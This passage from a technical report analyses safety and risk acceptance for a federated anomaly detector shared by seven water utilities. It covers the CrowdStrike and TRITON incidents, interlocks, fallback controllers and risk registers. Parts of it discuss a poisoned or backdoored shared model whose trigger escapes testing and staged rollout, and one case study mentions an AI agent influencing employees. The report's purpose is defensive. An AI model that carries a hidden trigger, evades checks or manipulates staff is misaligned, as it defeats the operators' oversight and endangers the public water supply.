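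Under the third policy, once the first full test is done, the utilities spend 25 days defining which changes are acceptable, and then one day a month checking that each new version stays within those limits. They might allow new parameters from the same seven sites if the model passes the replay at every site. A new member or a new kind of sensor would require a full test.

Limits that separate harmless changes from harmful ones are hard to choose. A limit on how far the parameters may move is easy to check, but it would not have worked in the experiment just described. The parameters moved by a distance of 36.0 in round 3, after which recall was 0.993, and by 36.6 in round 19, after which recall was 0.373.

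A failure in ordinary software shows what can go wrong with approval in advance. CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs on customers' computers, and it sends the program new detection rules between regular releases. The failure did not involve federated learning, and the rules were separate from the program's AI models. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company stress-tested a new type of rule on 5 March 2024, then released individual rules of that type after an automatic check. The first four worked as expected.

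According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. In the tests and the first four rules, the last field accepted any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value in that field. The automatic check passed the rule because it was also written for 21 values. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new rule and releasing new rules in stages.

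The utilities' replay could have the same weakness. If no recorded episode involves the emergency connection between two utilities, the parts of the model that respond to that connection can change in any way without affecting the replay's result. Retraining less often is probably better for a federation this small. Two new versions a year, one of them before winter, would need 30 days of full testing, and nobody has shown that monthly retraining would catch more faults.

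### The same error at every site

A federation sends its global model to all members, so an error that starts at one site can reach every control room on the same day. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance in a year of developing a fault that silences the alarm for stuck sensors. The table compares seven separate detectors that fail independently with one shared model:

| | Seven separate detectors | One shared model |
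|---|---|---|
| Average number of utilities affected | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that all seven are affected | Less than one in a billion | 5% |

The shared model makes the worst case far more likely, although it does not increase the average harm and in most years affects nobody. The utilities are least prepared for the worst case because they normally borrow pumps and staff from their neighbours, and E, F and G depend on the same few technicians. Frost makes this worse because it exposes all of a region's utilities to the untested condition in the same week.

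CrowdStrike's rule spread in this way. The company released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The affected devices were concentrated in large organisations, and TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Withdrawing the rule did not repair computers that had already crashed, and the number online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

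A failure at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 involved a machine-learning model, though again no federated learning and no attack. The model estimates whether a request to a website comes from a person or a program. It relies on a file that lists its input features, which Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes and sends to all its machines. A change to access permissions in a database caused duplicate entries in the file, which pushed the number of features above the receiving software's limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). Nobody had changed the model, and an engineer testing it would probably not have included the database in the test.

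Machines running the newer version of Cloudflare's software returned error pages, and most traffic recovered after about three hours. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked automated traffic would have turned away many genuine visitors. A detector that stops recognising stuck sensors resembles this second failure, because the program still runs and the screen looks normal. The seven utilities have 30 episodes a year between them, so the next one comes after 12 days on average, and even then somebody has to notice that the alarm should have sounded.

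## Protections that do not depend on the model

The float switch in utility B's tank stops the pump when the liquid reaches a fixed height, even if the shared detector has failed or an attacker has poisoned it. The switch works whether or not anyone has diagnosed or even noticed a problem with the model. The seven utilities cannot rule out unknown attacks and untested conditions, so the harm these cause depends largely on protections like this.

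### Limits built into the equipment

Some limits need no sensor, program or electricity. If B's tank is full while the pump delivers 180 cubic metres an hour and the town uses 60, an overflow pipe can carry the other 120 to a basin. A basin with 480 cubic metres of space gives a crew four hours to arrive before chlorinated water runs into the stream.

Valves can have a built-in limit too. When a valve closes suddenly, the momentum of the water becomes a pressure surge of

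$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $c$ the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe and $\Delta v$ the change in flow speed. With 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, 1,000 metres per second and 1 metre per second, the surge is a million pascals, or 10 bar, which could burst an old main. Slower closing over a time $T$ reduces it to about $2\rho L\,\Delta v/T$, where $L$ is the length of the pipe. For a two-kilometre pipe and a gearbox that needs 60 seconds to close the valve, that is 0.67 bar. An intruder can still order the valve to close, but cannot make it close quickly.

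### Interlocks and separate shutdown systems

An *interlock* is a fixed rule that forces or blocks an action under a certain condition. B's float switch works like this:

1. Rising water lifts the float, which opens an electrical contact.
2. The open contact cuts the current to a relay that holds the pump's power switch closed.
3. The power switch opens and the pump stops, whatever the controller commands.

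A broken wire also cuts the current, which stops the pump. Safety logic built from relays carries less risk of cyberattack, as Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, written for the US research organisation MITRE.

Refineries and chemical plants need more complicated rules, so they use a *safety instrumented system*, a separate set of sensors, controllers and valves that can halt the process. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes the controllers in these systems as ordinary industrial controllers with a stronger emphasis on reliability. They often have several main processors and check themselves for faults, and their designers plan how they will fail.

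### How much depends on independence

Suppose a utility lets a model control a pump, and the model produces a dangerous output once every ten years. A shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands should reduce this to 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ harmful events a year, or one in 10,000 years. The calculation assumes that whatever misleads the model leaves the shutdown system intact. If a share $\beta$ of the causes disables both, the rate is

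$$f_{\text{harm}} = f\,\bigl[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the rate of dangerous outputs and $p$ the probability that the shutdown system fails for other reasons. With $\beta$ = 5%, the result is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), or about 5.1 × 10⁻³ a year. That is one harmful event in 196 years, some fifty times as many as before.

| Share of causes that disable both | Harmful events a year if the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands | The same if it fails once in 10,000 |
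|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 5% | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 |

With shared causes at 5%, making the shutdown system ten times as reliable lowers the rate by less than 2%, while reducing shared causes to 1% lowers it by almost 80%. The utilities should therefore look for anything the model and the shutdown system have in common, such as a level sensor, a power supply or, at E, F and G, a technician who sets up both with the same laptop.

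An attacker who wants to cause harm will try to disable both, so no fixed percentage describes deliberate attacks. Established hazard analyses tend to miss such attacks. *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that analysts often discard scenarios requiring several independent events because the combined probability is so low. An intruder with access to all the components can cause those events together.

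### TRITON and the refinery's safety controllers

In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, known as TRITON, TRISIS or HatMan, targeted Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. Jeffries and colleagues cite findings by the security firm Mandiant that the attackers had been in the refinery operator's office network for at least a year before they got access to these controllers.

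The malware exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the controller's built-in software. *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, lists two flaws that government specialists and Schneider Electric found while investigating the malware.

The attackers also needed two ordinary mistakes. ICS-CERT states that the malware required unrestricted access to the safety network and worked only if the controller's physical key switch was set to "PROGRAM", the position for changing its software. Jeffries and colleagues report that the refinery had not properly separated the safety network and that poor security practices left the controllers open to reprogramming. Turning the key away from "PROGRAM" would probably have stopped this version of the malware, even though nobody yet knew about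 the flaws.

The controllers did fail safely, shutting the process down when a check of their code failed. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the malware was supposed to disable the safety system while the plant appeared to run normally, but instead caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. Nobody has proved these allegations in court. The refinery's usual support team for the safety system did not recognise the attack, and the company called in security specialists only after repeated failures.

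A weakened safety system does not by itself disturb a process that is working properly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed this assessment from ICS-CERT in an alert, which warned that the malware could be very damaging if combined with an attack on the process itself. CISA thinks the attackers probably planned such a combination, although the other part has never been found. The security company FireEye later found the same group at a second critical infrastructure facility.

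TRITON is good evidence that $\beta$ is not zero even for a separate, specialised safety layer, but one case is not enough to estimate $\beta$. A float switch wired to a relay has no software to exploit, but the contractor's technicians could still wire it wrongly at all three utilities they serve.

### Safety responses that help an attacker

A safety system can also work as planned and give an intruder a new route, because people connect equipment and change settings when they respond to a fault. Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, developed a method for finding such routes before an attacker does. It combines an attack graph with two kinds of diagram from safety engineering:

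- A fault tree shows how small faults combine into a serious failure.
- An event tree lists the planned responses to a fault in order, and what follows if operators carry out each one or omit it.

Software translates every step in all three into an action with conditions and effects. For example, an operator's check may require a visible alarm and may connect another computer to the network. A planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the intruder's first foothold to a chosen accident.

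The test system simulated the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, with virtual machines for the operator panel, the controller and an engineering workstation. It included 32 faults and about 190 planned responses, five or six for each fault. The researchers asked whether an intruder in the office network could cause the reactor to rupture.

With only the attack graph and the fault tree, the planner found a way to disturb the reactor's pressure but no route to a rupture. It found one after Podder and colleagues added the safety responses. Under the procedure for a failed pressure sensor, operators had to check the controller's program from the engineering workstation, which was normally off the network. Once they connected it, the intruder could use it to alter the program, and the fault escalated. Podder and colleagues confirmed the steps by replaying them on their test system. Isolating the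 workstation during the check blocked the route.

Omitting the check also blocked the route, but that would be a poor remedy in a real plant, where the check may detect tampering with the controller. The method does not cover zero-day vulnerabilities and, like the search that Jamieson et al. propose, is limited to what experts have put into the model.

The seven utilities have a comparable procedure. When a tank alarm sounds at utility E, F or G, the operator calls the contractor, who opens a remote connection to the pump controller. Anyone who can cause false alarms through the shared model can choose when that connection opens. The contractor could instead send a technician with a laptop that never connects to another network. According to ICS-CERT, Schneider Electric recommends a similar rule for computers that program its safety controllers.

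### When stopping is dangerous

The refinery lost production when it shut down, but a water utility that stops pumping may leave a hospital without water. Turning the pump off is therefore safe only for a limited time, which depends on demand. Suppose B's tank holds 600 cubic metres above its minimum level. That supply lasts ten hours at night, when the town uses 60 cubic metres an hour, but only two and a half hours in the morning, when it uses 240.

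B can install another float switch, low in the tank, to start the pump. B must then decide which switch takes priority if a fault makes both act at once. If the overflow runs safely into a basin, the low switch should take priority, because spilt water does less harm than an empty main. Without the basin, neither choice is clearly safe.

Electricity supply has the same difficulty because generation has to match consumption at every moment. When a generator disconnects to avoid damage, the grid is left short of power and its frequency falls. If the low frequency makes other generators disconnect for their own protection, the shortage grows and can end in a blackout.

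If all seven utilities let the shared detector stop their pumps, false alarms during a week of frost could stop pumps at all of them in the same hour, when demand is high. A utility that automates its response should therefore limit each stop to a set time, after which ordinary level control resumes. The joint service company should not be able to stop any pump.

### A simple controller in reserve

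Where stopping the plant is dangerous, a simpler controller can take over and keep it running. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called *Simplex*, in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers can verify, and switching logic that selects which one controls the equipment.

Suppose B lets a federated model choose when to pump so that it can use cheap electricity. Every minute, the system does the following:

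1. The model proposes to run or stop the pump.
2. The switching logic calculates how far the level could move, in the worst case, before the simple controller could correct it.
3. If the level would stay within its limits, the proposal goes to the pump.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. It starts the pump at a low level and stops it at a high one.

In the worst case for an overflow, the pump runs while the town uses no water. The level then rises by 180/200 = 0.9 metres an hour, or 1.5 centimetres a minute. The simple controller has to take over about 10 centimetres below the upper limit to allow one minute until the next check, two minutes for the pump to stop and 5 centimetres for sensor error.

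The lower limit needs a much larger margin. In the morning the town uses 240 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls even with the pump running:

$$\frac{240-180}{200} = 0.3 \text{ metres an hour}$$

With the same delays and sensor error, the simple controller must take over about 70 centimetres above the lower limit to get through a two-hour peak.

These calculations do not use the model, so they hold even if its training data were falsified or the sites failed attestation. They do rely on assumptions about the plant. A burst main that raises consumption to 400 cubic metres an hour would use up the 70 centimetres in under 40 minutes. A stuck level sensor would give the switching logic a wrong reading, so the logic needs its own sensor and a computer that the intruder cannot reach from the training computer.

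*FedCARE* (Mostafa, Haj Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) combines a federated model with fixed rules. The system rates the urgency of messages in an industrial sensor network so that the network can send the most urgent ones along several paths. If the model's confidence is low, the rules alone set the rating. If it is high, the system uses the more urgent of the model's and the rules' ratings.

In this design, using the more urgent of the model's rating and the rules' rating protects more than testing the model's confidence. A poisoned model can be confident and wrong, so the confidence test may not trigger. Even then, the model can only raise the urgency set by the rules, not lower it. Up to half of the nodes failed in the simulated networks, but the model stayed in its start-up phase throughout, so the rules set every rating. The tests therefore do not show how well the combination works with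 a trained model.

The utilities can apply the same principle by sounding the alarm whenever either the model or a fixed check of the tank's balance detects a contradiction. A poisoned model then could not silence an alarm raised by the balance check. Operators would get false alarms from both, and false readings that satisfy the balance would still pass the fixed check.

### One-way links

A *data diode* is a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, for example an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a receiver at the other. It cannot replace the connection to the aggregator, because updates have to leave the site and the global model has to return. It can separate the training computer from the pumps:

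1. The control network sends its sensor readings through the diode to a copy of the archive in another network.
2. The training computer uses the copy and exchanges models with the aggregator over an ordinary connection.
3. The detector runs on the same side as the training computer and shows its alarms on a separate screen in the control room.

An intruder who reaches A's training computer through the aggregator could still suppress real alarms or raise false ones, but would have no network route from there to a pump controller. The sender gets no confirmation that readings have arrived, so it has to send them more than once or accept that some get lost. The diode also rules out automatic control by the model, so B cannot use it if the model is to choose pumping times. The diode gives little protection if the contractor keeps a separate remote connection to the controllers.

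### One site first, and a way back

Releasing a new global model to one utility first limits how many a bad version can affect:

1. B runs the new version next to the old one, and its operators respond only to the old one.
2. After two weeks, engineers compare the alarms and feed both versions edited recordings in which a sensor sticks.
3. B switches to the new version, followed by G, whose hilltop reservoir makes it the most unusual site.
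4. The others follow in small groups, with E and F on different days because they share a contractor.

A fault that causes crashes or many false alarms will probably show up at B within days, but a silent one may not. The seven utilities have about 30 relevant episodes a year, so a single site averages 0.36 a month, and the chance of at least one in a given month is $1-e^{-0.36}$, or 30%. A month of live operation at B would therefore probably not reveal that a new version never raises an alarm, which is why the edited recordings matter. A backdoor whose trigger occurs only at A could still pass every stage.

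If a model version is faulty, each utility should be able to restore an earlier one without help from the aggregator. To do this, it needs a protected local copy of the earlier model, along with that model's alarm threshold and input scaling. If the scaling changed when utility H joined with its tall water towers, an old model using the new scaling would misread every tank. The utilities should keep security fixes separate from model versions. Otherwise, waiting for B's trial would delay an urgent fix, and restoring an old model could bring back a known flaw.

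Deciding how far to go back can be hard. If E's meter software began to send bad data in March and nobody notices until September, every model trained since March is suspect. The utilities need a record of which sites contributed to each version, and they must correct E's archive before the next round, or training will reproduce the fault. If no older version fits the plants as they are now, the utilities would have to rely on the fixed balance check and more frequent inspections.

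### Designing out the worst consequence

*Cyber-informed engineering*, which Idaho National Laboratory develops for the US Department of Energy, begins with the consequences an operator could not tolerate and changes the physical design so that a digital failure cannot produce them. For a water utility, the steps might be:

1. List the worst outcomes, such as a burst trunk main or a town without water for a day.
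2. Identify the commands, settings or false readings that could produce each one, regardless of who or what causes them.
3. Change the equipment so that these no longer lead to the outcome.
4. Protect the remaining digital functions with conventional security.

An intruder might get into a pumping station by many routes, but the station can injure people or cut off a town's water in only a few ways. The approach is well suited to unknown attack paths because one overflow basin limits the harm from every attack that overfills the tank.

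Operators can add this to the analyses they already do. Wright and colleagues reviewed six established methods and found that hazard analysis often overlooks causes that come through computers. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for instance, examines deviations such as "more level" or "no flow". Analysts can keep its worksheet and add a column for deliberate causes:

| Deviation | Cause by chance | Deliberate cause | Change to the design |
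|---|---|---|---|
| More level in the tank | Level sensor sticks | Intruder falsifies the level while the pump runs | Overflow pipe and basin |
| More pressure in the main | Valve motor malfunctions | Intruder closes the valve at full flow | Gearbox that needs 60 seconds |
| No flow to the town | Power failure | Intruder stops the pumps through their controllers | Manual start switch that bypasses the controller, and a standby generator |

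Layers of protection analysis, another of the six, counts the independent barriers between a cause and an accident. The analyst should ask whether one intruder or one contractor could disable several of these barriers, which is the kind of shared failure that $\beta$ represents.

The laboratory's report offers a starting point for combining the methods. It does not provide a finished procedure or measure how much harm the combination prevents. According to the report, most hazard analyses give little guidance on developing scenarios, so completeness is difficult to ensure. A list of consequences is shorter than a list of attacks, but it can also be incomplete.

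### Harm below the limits

A protection that acts at a limit does nothing while the plant stays below that limit. If a main at E leaks five cubic metres an hour and the detector misses it, no float switch or relief valve will react, because levels and pressures remain normal. Only another method of detection, such as a monthly comparison of the water pumped with the water billed, can catch a leak like this.

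Slow damage can escape these protections in the same way. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes manipulation that changes a sensor value over hours while keeping each reading within the normal range. It also describes how Stuxnet wore out uranium centrifuges by varying their speed while replaying normal data to the operators. A faulty model could do something similar by starting a pump twelve times an hour instead of twice. Each start is permissible, but the motor wears out early. A timer relay could limit the number of starts if somebody has anticipated this kind of wear.

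Some hazards leave no safe state to switch to. If B suspects contamination, closing the supply leaves the fire service without water, and keeping it open exposes people who drink it. B can tell residents to boil their water, but boiling works against germs and not against most chemicals. Somebody has to accept the risk that remains. In other cases, people can run the pumps by hand until the automatic system is trustworthy again, but that takes staff at every station. If E, F and G have four stations each and lose automatic control in the same frost, their contractor would have to cover twelve stations with the same few technicians.

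## How the remaining risk is recorded, accepted and revised

If the contractor cannot staff twelve stations in a frost and nobody has decided what happens then, E, F and G have accepted that risk without discussing it. To accept it deliberately, they have to write it down, compare it with the level of risk they will tolerate, and find someone with the authority to sign. IEC 62443-3-2, the international standard for assessing security risks when designing industrial control systems, has a procedure for this.

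### From a drawing to a signature

ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021) describes seven steps:

1. Define the system, including its perimeter and every access point.
2. Make an initial assessment of the worst consequences, assuming that an attack succeeds.
3. Divide the system into *zones*, groups of equipment with common security requirements, and *conduits*, the groups of communication channels that connect zones.
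4. Compare the initial risk with the tolerable risk. If it is no higher, go straight to step 6.
5. Assess each zone and conduit in detail. Estimate likelihood and consequences without protections, then with them, and add protections until the residual risk is tolerable.
6. Document the security requirements, assumptions and constraints.
7. Obtain the approval of the asset owner, usually the company that operates the plant.

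The first and third steps would probably have exposed the contractor's remote-access program. The standard puts equipment that connects temporarily, such as a maintenance laptop, in its own zone, and does the same for equipment that connects through outside networks. An assessor at E would have to ask which laptops and outside networks are involved.

The last step matters because the engineers who assess a risk rarely have the authority to accept it. The managers responsible for the process have to do that.

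Companies commonly compare risks using a matrix of severity and likelihood. The Alliance reproduces an example with three severity classes and five likelihood classes. In the matrix, 5 is the highest likelihood, but in the accompanying scale it means "remote". Someone who combined the two as printed would rate an almost certain fatal event as medium-low and a remote one as high. The seven utilities should agree on one matrix and use words instead of numbers for likelihood.

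### Seven owners and one joint risk

Every organisation that operates a control system has its own tolerance for risk (ISA, 2020, introduction). A federation of seven utilities therefore has seven tolerances, and it also has trouble with the first step of the assessment, deciding what belongs to the system. The Alliance holds that cloud services belong to the system if they perform functions of the plant's control levels. On that reading, the aggregator could belong in all seven assessments. The training computer at G belongs only in G's assessment, although one attack route to A starts there.

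Separate assessments can also underrate the harm. Suppose a faulty model version contributes to a 36-hour loss of supply at all seven utilities, and everyone agrees that this is "possible". On the Alliance's example scale, an outage at one site counts as medium severity if it lasts less than two days, while an outage at several sites counts as high after one day:

| Who assesses the outage | Severity | Risk |
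|---|---|---|
| Each utility, for its own site | Medium | Medium |
| Somebody looking at all seven | High | Medium-high |

If every utility tolerates medium risk, all seven will sign. The joint risk is above the limit, but no signature refers to it.

No single party can accept the remaining risk alone. The joint service company runs the aggregator but has no customers who could lose their water. Utility A can accept a risk to its own town but not to Utility G's. A majority vote would let four utilities accept a risk on behalf of three others that objected. Unanimous approval is slower but more suitable, provided that any utility can disconnect from the aggregator and keep running an earlier model. After each departure, the remaining utilities must reassess the risk, because their sites' weight in the model has changed.

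### A register for the seven utilities

A *risk register* lists the risks that remain and who is responsible for each. The utilities' register assumes that they have adopted the median as their aggregation rule and installed the physical protections from the previous section:

| Remaining risk | Why the evidence does not cover it | What limits the harm | What reopens the assessment | Who accepts it |
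|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown flaw in the contractor's program lets an intruder into E, F and G | The penetration test excluded the contractor's laptops | Median aggregation, float switches | A login with no matching repair job | E, F and G for their plants, all seven for the model |
| An unknown flaw in the training software lets an intruder move from the aggregator to a plant | Testers can miss flaws that nobody has described | Data diode between pumps and training computer | A security bulletin, or an unexplained program on a training computer | Each utility for its plant |
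| The global model contains a backdoor | Random tests almost never include the trigger | Fixed check of the tank's balance | The balance check raises an alarm and the model does not | All seven |
| False readings satisfy the tank's balance | Nothing in the data looks abnormal | Float switch, overflow basin | A float switch stops a pump with no earlier alarm | Each utility |
| The model fails in hard frost | The recordings come from two mild winters | Fixed balance check, extra staff on call | A forecast of three days below −10 °C | Each utility |
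| A faulty version reaches every site | A month's trial at B may include no relevant episode | Staged release, earlier version stored on site | Any utility restores an earlier version | All seven |
| A small leak goes unnoticed | The recorded episodes all concern tank levels | Monthly comparison of water pumped and billed | An unexplained loss above 5% | Each utility |

The float switch entry is especially useful because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the cause of a failure. If the switch stops a pump without an earlier alarm, the detector has failed, whether the cause was an intruder, a poisoned model or a dirty sensor. The utilities should therefore record every float switch activation, which requires a counter on the relay and someone to read it.

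VDMA's *Applied Risk Management for Plant Operators & Asset Owners* (2025), a guide from the German machinery industry association, lists accepting a risk as one option, along with transferring it (for example, through insurance), removing it by changing the design, and adding organisational safeguards. Insurance would pay for flooded electrical equipment at B, but it would not supply a hospital with water.

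### Residual risks listed mechanism by mechanism

Research papers rarely provide material for such a register. An exception is Aydin (2026), in *A Federated Multi-Agent Communication Framework for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, which proposes a system called FMAD. Five kinds of software agent would defend connected devices against floods of traffic: they monitor the network, detect attacks, train a shared model, secure the messages and respond. For each security mechanism, the paper states a limitation, which it treats as a residual risk. Most of them have a counterpart at the utilities:

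| Mechanism in FMAD | What remains | At the seven utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, authenticated messages | A compromised agent can send harmful content | An intruder at G sends a correctly encrypted update |
| Certificates and signatures | Stolen credentials allow impersonation | One contractor password may open E, F and G |
| Tamper-evident log | It records an action but not whether the action was legitimate | The log shows that E sent an update, not that its meters were right |
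| Protected transmission of updates | Compromised members can still submit malicious updates | False readings at F reach the aggregator intact |
| Federated averaging | Nobody has tested the robust alternatives in this system | The median's limits at these seven sites are unmeasured |

This is more useful than a claim that encryption and a log make the system secure. But it fills only the first two columns of a risk register, because it doesn't state who accepts each risk or what observation would require the risk to be reassessed.

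The limitations also come from reasoning about the design. Aydin built and tested only the agent that detects attacks, and ran no federated training. That agent reached 99.89% accuracy in a single run on recorded traffic. Its inputs included the sender's and receiver's network addresses, so it may partly have learned which machines attacked in that recording. The accuracy figure is not evidence for or against any row of the table, and Aydin says it does not validate the whole framework.

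### Whether unknown flaws should have probabilities

Some entries in the utilities' register can include a number, such as the 4.9% limit on missed episodes or the rate at which float switches stick. No comparable record exists for unknown flaws in the contractor's program.

Engineers disagree about what to write in that case. According to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, a detailed assessment must estimate likelihood as a frequency or probability, and should address the uncertainty in that estimate. The Alliance also describes consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, a method from Idaho National Laboratory in which analysts assume that an attacker who targets a critical system will succeed. They therefore always set likelihood to one and concentrate on consequences.

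The practical reason to estimate how likely attacks are is to decide which improvements to fund. If every severe attack is treated as certain, an operator with money for only two of ten improvements cannot tell which to choose. An operator who refuses to write down a number still makes a judgement by choosing what to spend the money on.

Opponents reply that such a number looks like a measurement but isn't one. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, a 2025 guide from the British standards body BSI, warns against relying too heavily on generic probability tables for complex digital technology, particularly because adversaries do not cause failures the way worn components do. An estimate of an attack's likelihood can also become wrong overnight if somebody publishes the flaw it exploits.

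VDMA's worked example shows how little information a risk rating can contain. If an attacker who has reached a firewall exploits an unknown flaw in it, the example rates the likelihood as "medium" and the risk as medium-high, falling to medium-low with protections. Guessing the firewall's password gets the same three ratings. The recommended protections against the unknown flaw include software updates and vulnerability scanning, which help only once somebody has found the flaw. Others, such as dividing the network, would work before then.

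In the same example, altered sensor readings or actuator responses remain a high risk even after treatment, because no preventive control is effective. The next row lists a low residual risk for fake sensor data that mislead operators. An attacker who falsifies the tank level at B fits both descriptions. VDMA presents its ratings as illustrations to be adjusted, and a utility that copied them would have to choose between the two ratings for this attack.

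Probabilities are better used to check whether the decision depends on them. Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance that an attacker exploits an unknown flaw in the contractor's program at 0.05%, 2% and 20%. If the severity is high, the Alliance's example matrix rates the risk as medium-high for the first estimate and high for the other two. If the utilities tolerate at most medium risk, all three estimates lead to the same decision. Only an estimate below 0.01% would change it, and nobody can defend one that low.

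The same approach works for spending. If an overflow basin costs €40,000, lasts 20 years and prevents €500,000 of damage per overflow, it pays for itself when the chance of an overflow exceeds

$$\frac{40{,}000}{20\times 500{,}000}=0.4\%\ \text{a year}$$

The utility does not have to choose between 2% and 20%. It should still assume the intrusion will happen when it checks whether the basin is large enough, because the size of the flood doesn't depend on how likely it is.

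### Stating what lies inside the boundary

A manager who signs the register needs to know which system the evidence describes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a well-made safety case no longer proves that the people behind it understand the system, partly because AI can now write documents that merely look coherent. The paper's method, which extends Assurance 2.0, requires the decision-maker to show that they understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be taking.

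One of their test questions concerns the boundary directly: does the case become coherent only because somebody has narrowed the system? For the utilities, the answer is yes. The claim that no single corrupted site can prevent the alarm seemed sufficient only while the contractor was outside the system. The method also asks the decision-maker to predict what would happen to the argument if the boundary moved. A statement that makes this possible could be one page long:

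| | Inside the assured boundary | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Seven training computers, the aggregator, the connections between them | Contractor's laptops, radio links to remote tanks |
| Model | The tested version, with its alarm threshold and input scaling | Every retrained version until it has passed its own tests |
| Conditions | Demand as in two mild winters, all seven sites taking part | Hard frost, burst mains, an eighth member |
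| Attacks | The twelve on the list | Unknown flaws, several sites corrupted together |
| Use | Advice to an operator | Automatic control of a pump |

The right-hand column will always be incomplete because people can't list what they haven't thought of. In doubtful cases, readers should therefore treat anything not named in the left-hand column as out of scope.

Some simplifications inside the boundary are harmless. Barrett and colleagues use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term *felicitous falsehood* for a statement that is not literally true but true enough to help, such as treating the water in B's tank as perfectly level. The assumption that the seven sites are independent does not qualify, because it left out more than four fifths of the estimated risk that corrupted sites exceed the aggregation rule's limit.

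The decision-maker also keeps a list of what they do not understand, noting how well they grasp each item and whether their decision depends on it. A manager at B need not know how an autoencoder computes its error, because only its test results matter for the decision, but does need to know who can log in to the training computers. If the manager relies on an engineer for that information, the statement should explain why this trust is justified.

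Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted to use an AI coding agent. When they could not make a convincing case for deploying the agent, they widened the system to include the company's software development process and the robots' surroundings, and added controls. They also reduced the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. The utilities could similarly approve the detector for a year of operation alongside the existing alarms, instead of approving it without a time limit.

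There is little evidence for the method. Four people worked on the trial for twelve weeks, and no decision-maker took the tests of understanding that the team had designed. The trial did reveal omissions in the team's case, such as the possibility of the AI influencing employees, which the team noticed only when they compared the case with a report on insider threats.

### Keeping the case current

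An assurance case may become wrong within months. The Alliance recommends repeating the assessment at a set interval and reviewing incidents, changes and audit results since the last one. At least one senior member of the assessment team should have no part in running or maintaining the plant. VDMA says a significant change to the system, a new threat or a newly discovered vulnerability should also trigger a reassessment.

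Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed going further in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). In a *dynamic safety case*, data from operation continually update the argument. The work consists of four activities, shown here for utility B:

1. Identify the assumptions that the argument depends on. One is that the town uses between 40 and 80 cubic metres an hour at night.
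2. Monitor them. The flow meter already measures this.
3. Analyse what a deviation means for the claims. At 150 cubic metres an hour, the replay no longer supports the limit on missed episodes.
4. Respond by changing the system, its operation or the argument. B suspends the claim, tells the night shift to rely on the fixed balance check, and reopens the entry on frost.

Operating data can also strengthen or weaken a risk estimate. Suppose the utilities keep one model version for a year and it encounters 30 new episodes. If it catches them all, the tested total rises to 90 and the upper limit on missed episodes falls from 4.9% to 3.3%. If it misses one, the limit rises only to 5.2%. A rule that reopened the case when the limit passed 6% would not be triggered, although the miss might be the first sign of a backdoor. Any missed episode should therefore lead to an investigation, whatever its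 effect on the limit.

The utilities will learn that the model missed an episode only if something else detects it, such as the balance check, a float switch or an operator on a round.

Monitoring covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, so broad rules help. The rule "No connection to a training computer except the two on the list" would reveal the contractor's program on its first use, even if nobody had heard of it. Monitoring software is also a new target, and Barrett and colleagues note that an attack on the means of assurance can itself be a path to harm. An intruder who can edit the list of permitted connections can add their own connection to avoid detection.

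Updating an assurance case by hand takes time, but software can do some of the work. *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS* (Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu, 2025) describes software, illustrated with a railway traffic control system, that combines hazard analysis, threat modelling and formal verification to find sequences of attack steps that violate a safety requirement. The software then writes the corresponding parts of an assurance case, which show whether the system stays within acceptable risk while under attack. Such a tool could reduce the work the utilities must do to redo the argument when H joins, but it would analyse only the architecture it is given.

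### What laws and official guidance ask for

The main rules all allow some risk to remain in a system, but they differ in who is held responsible and what that party has to justify.

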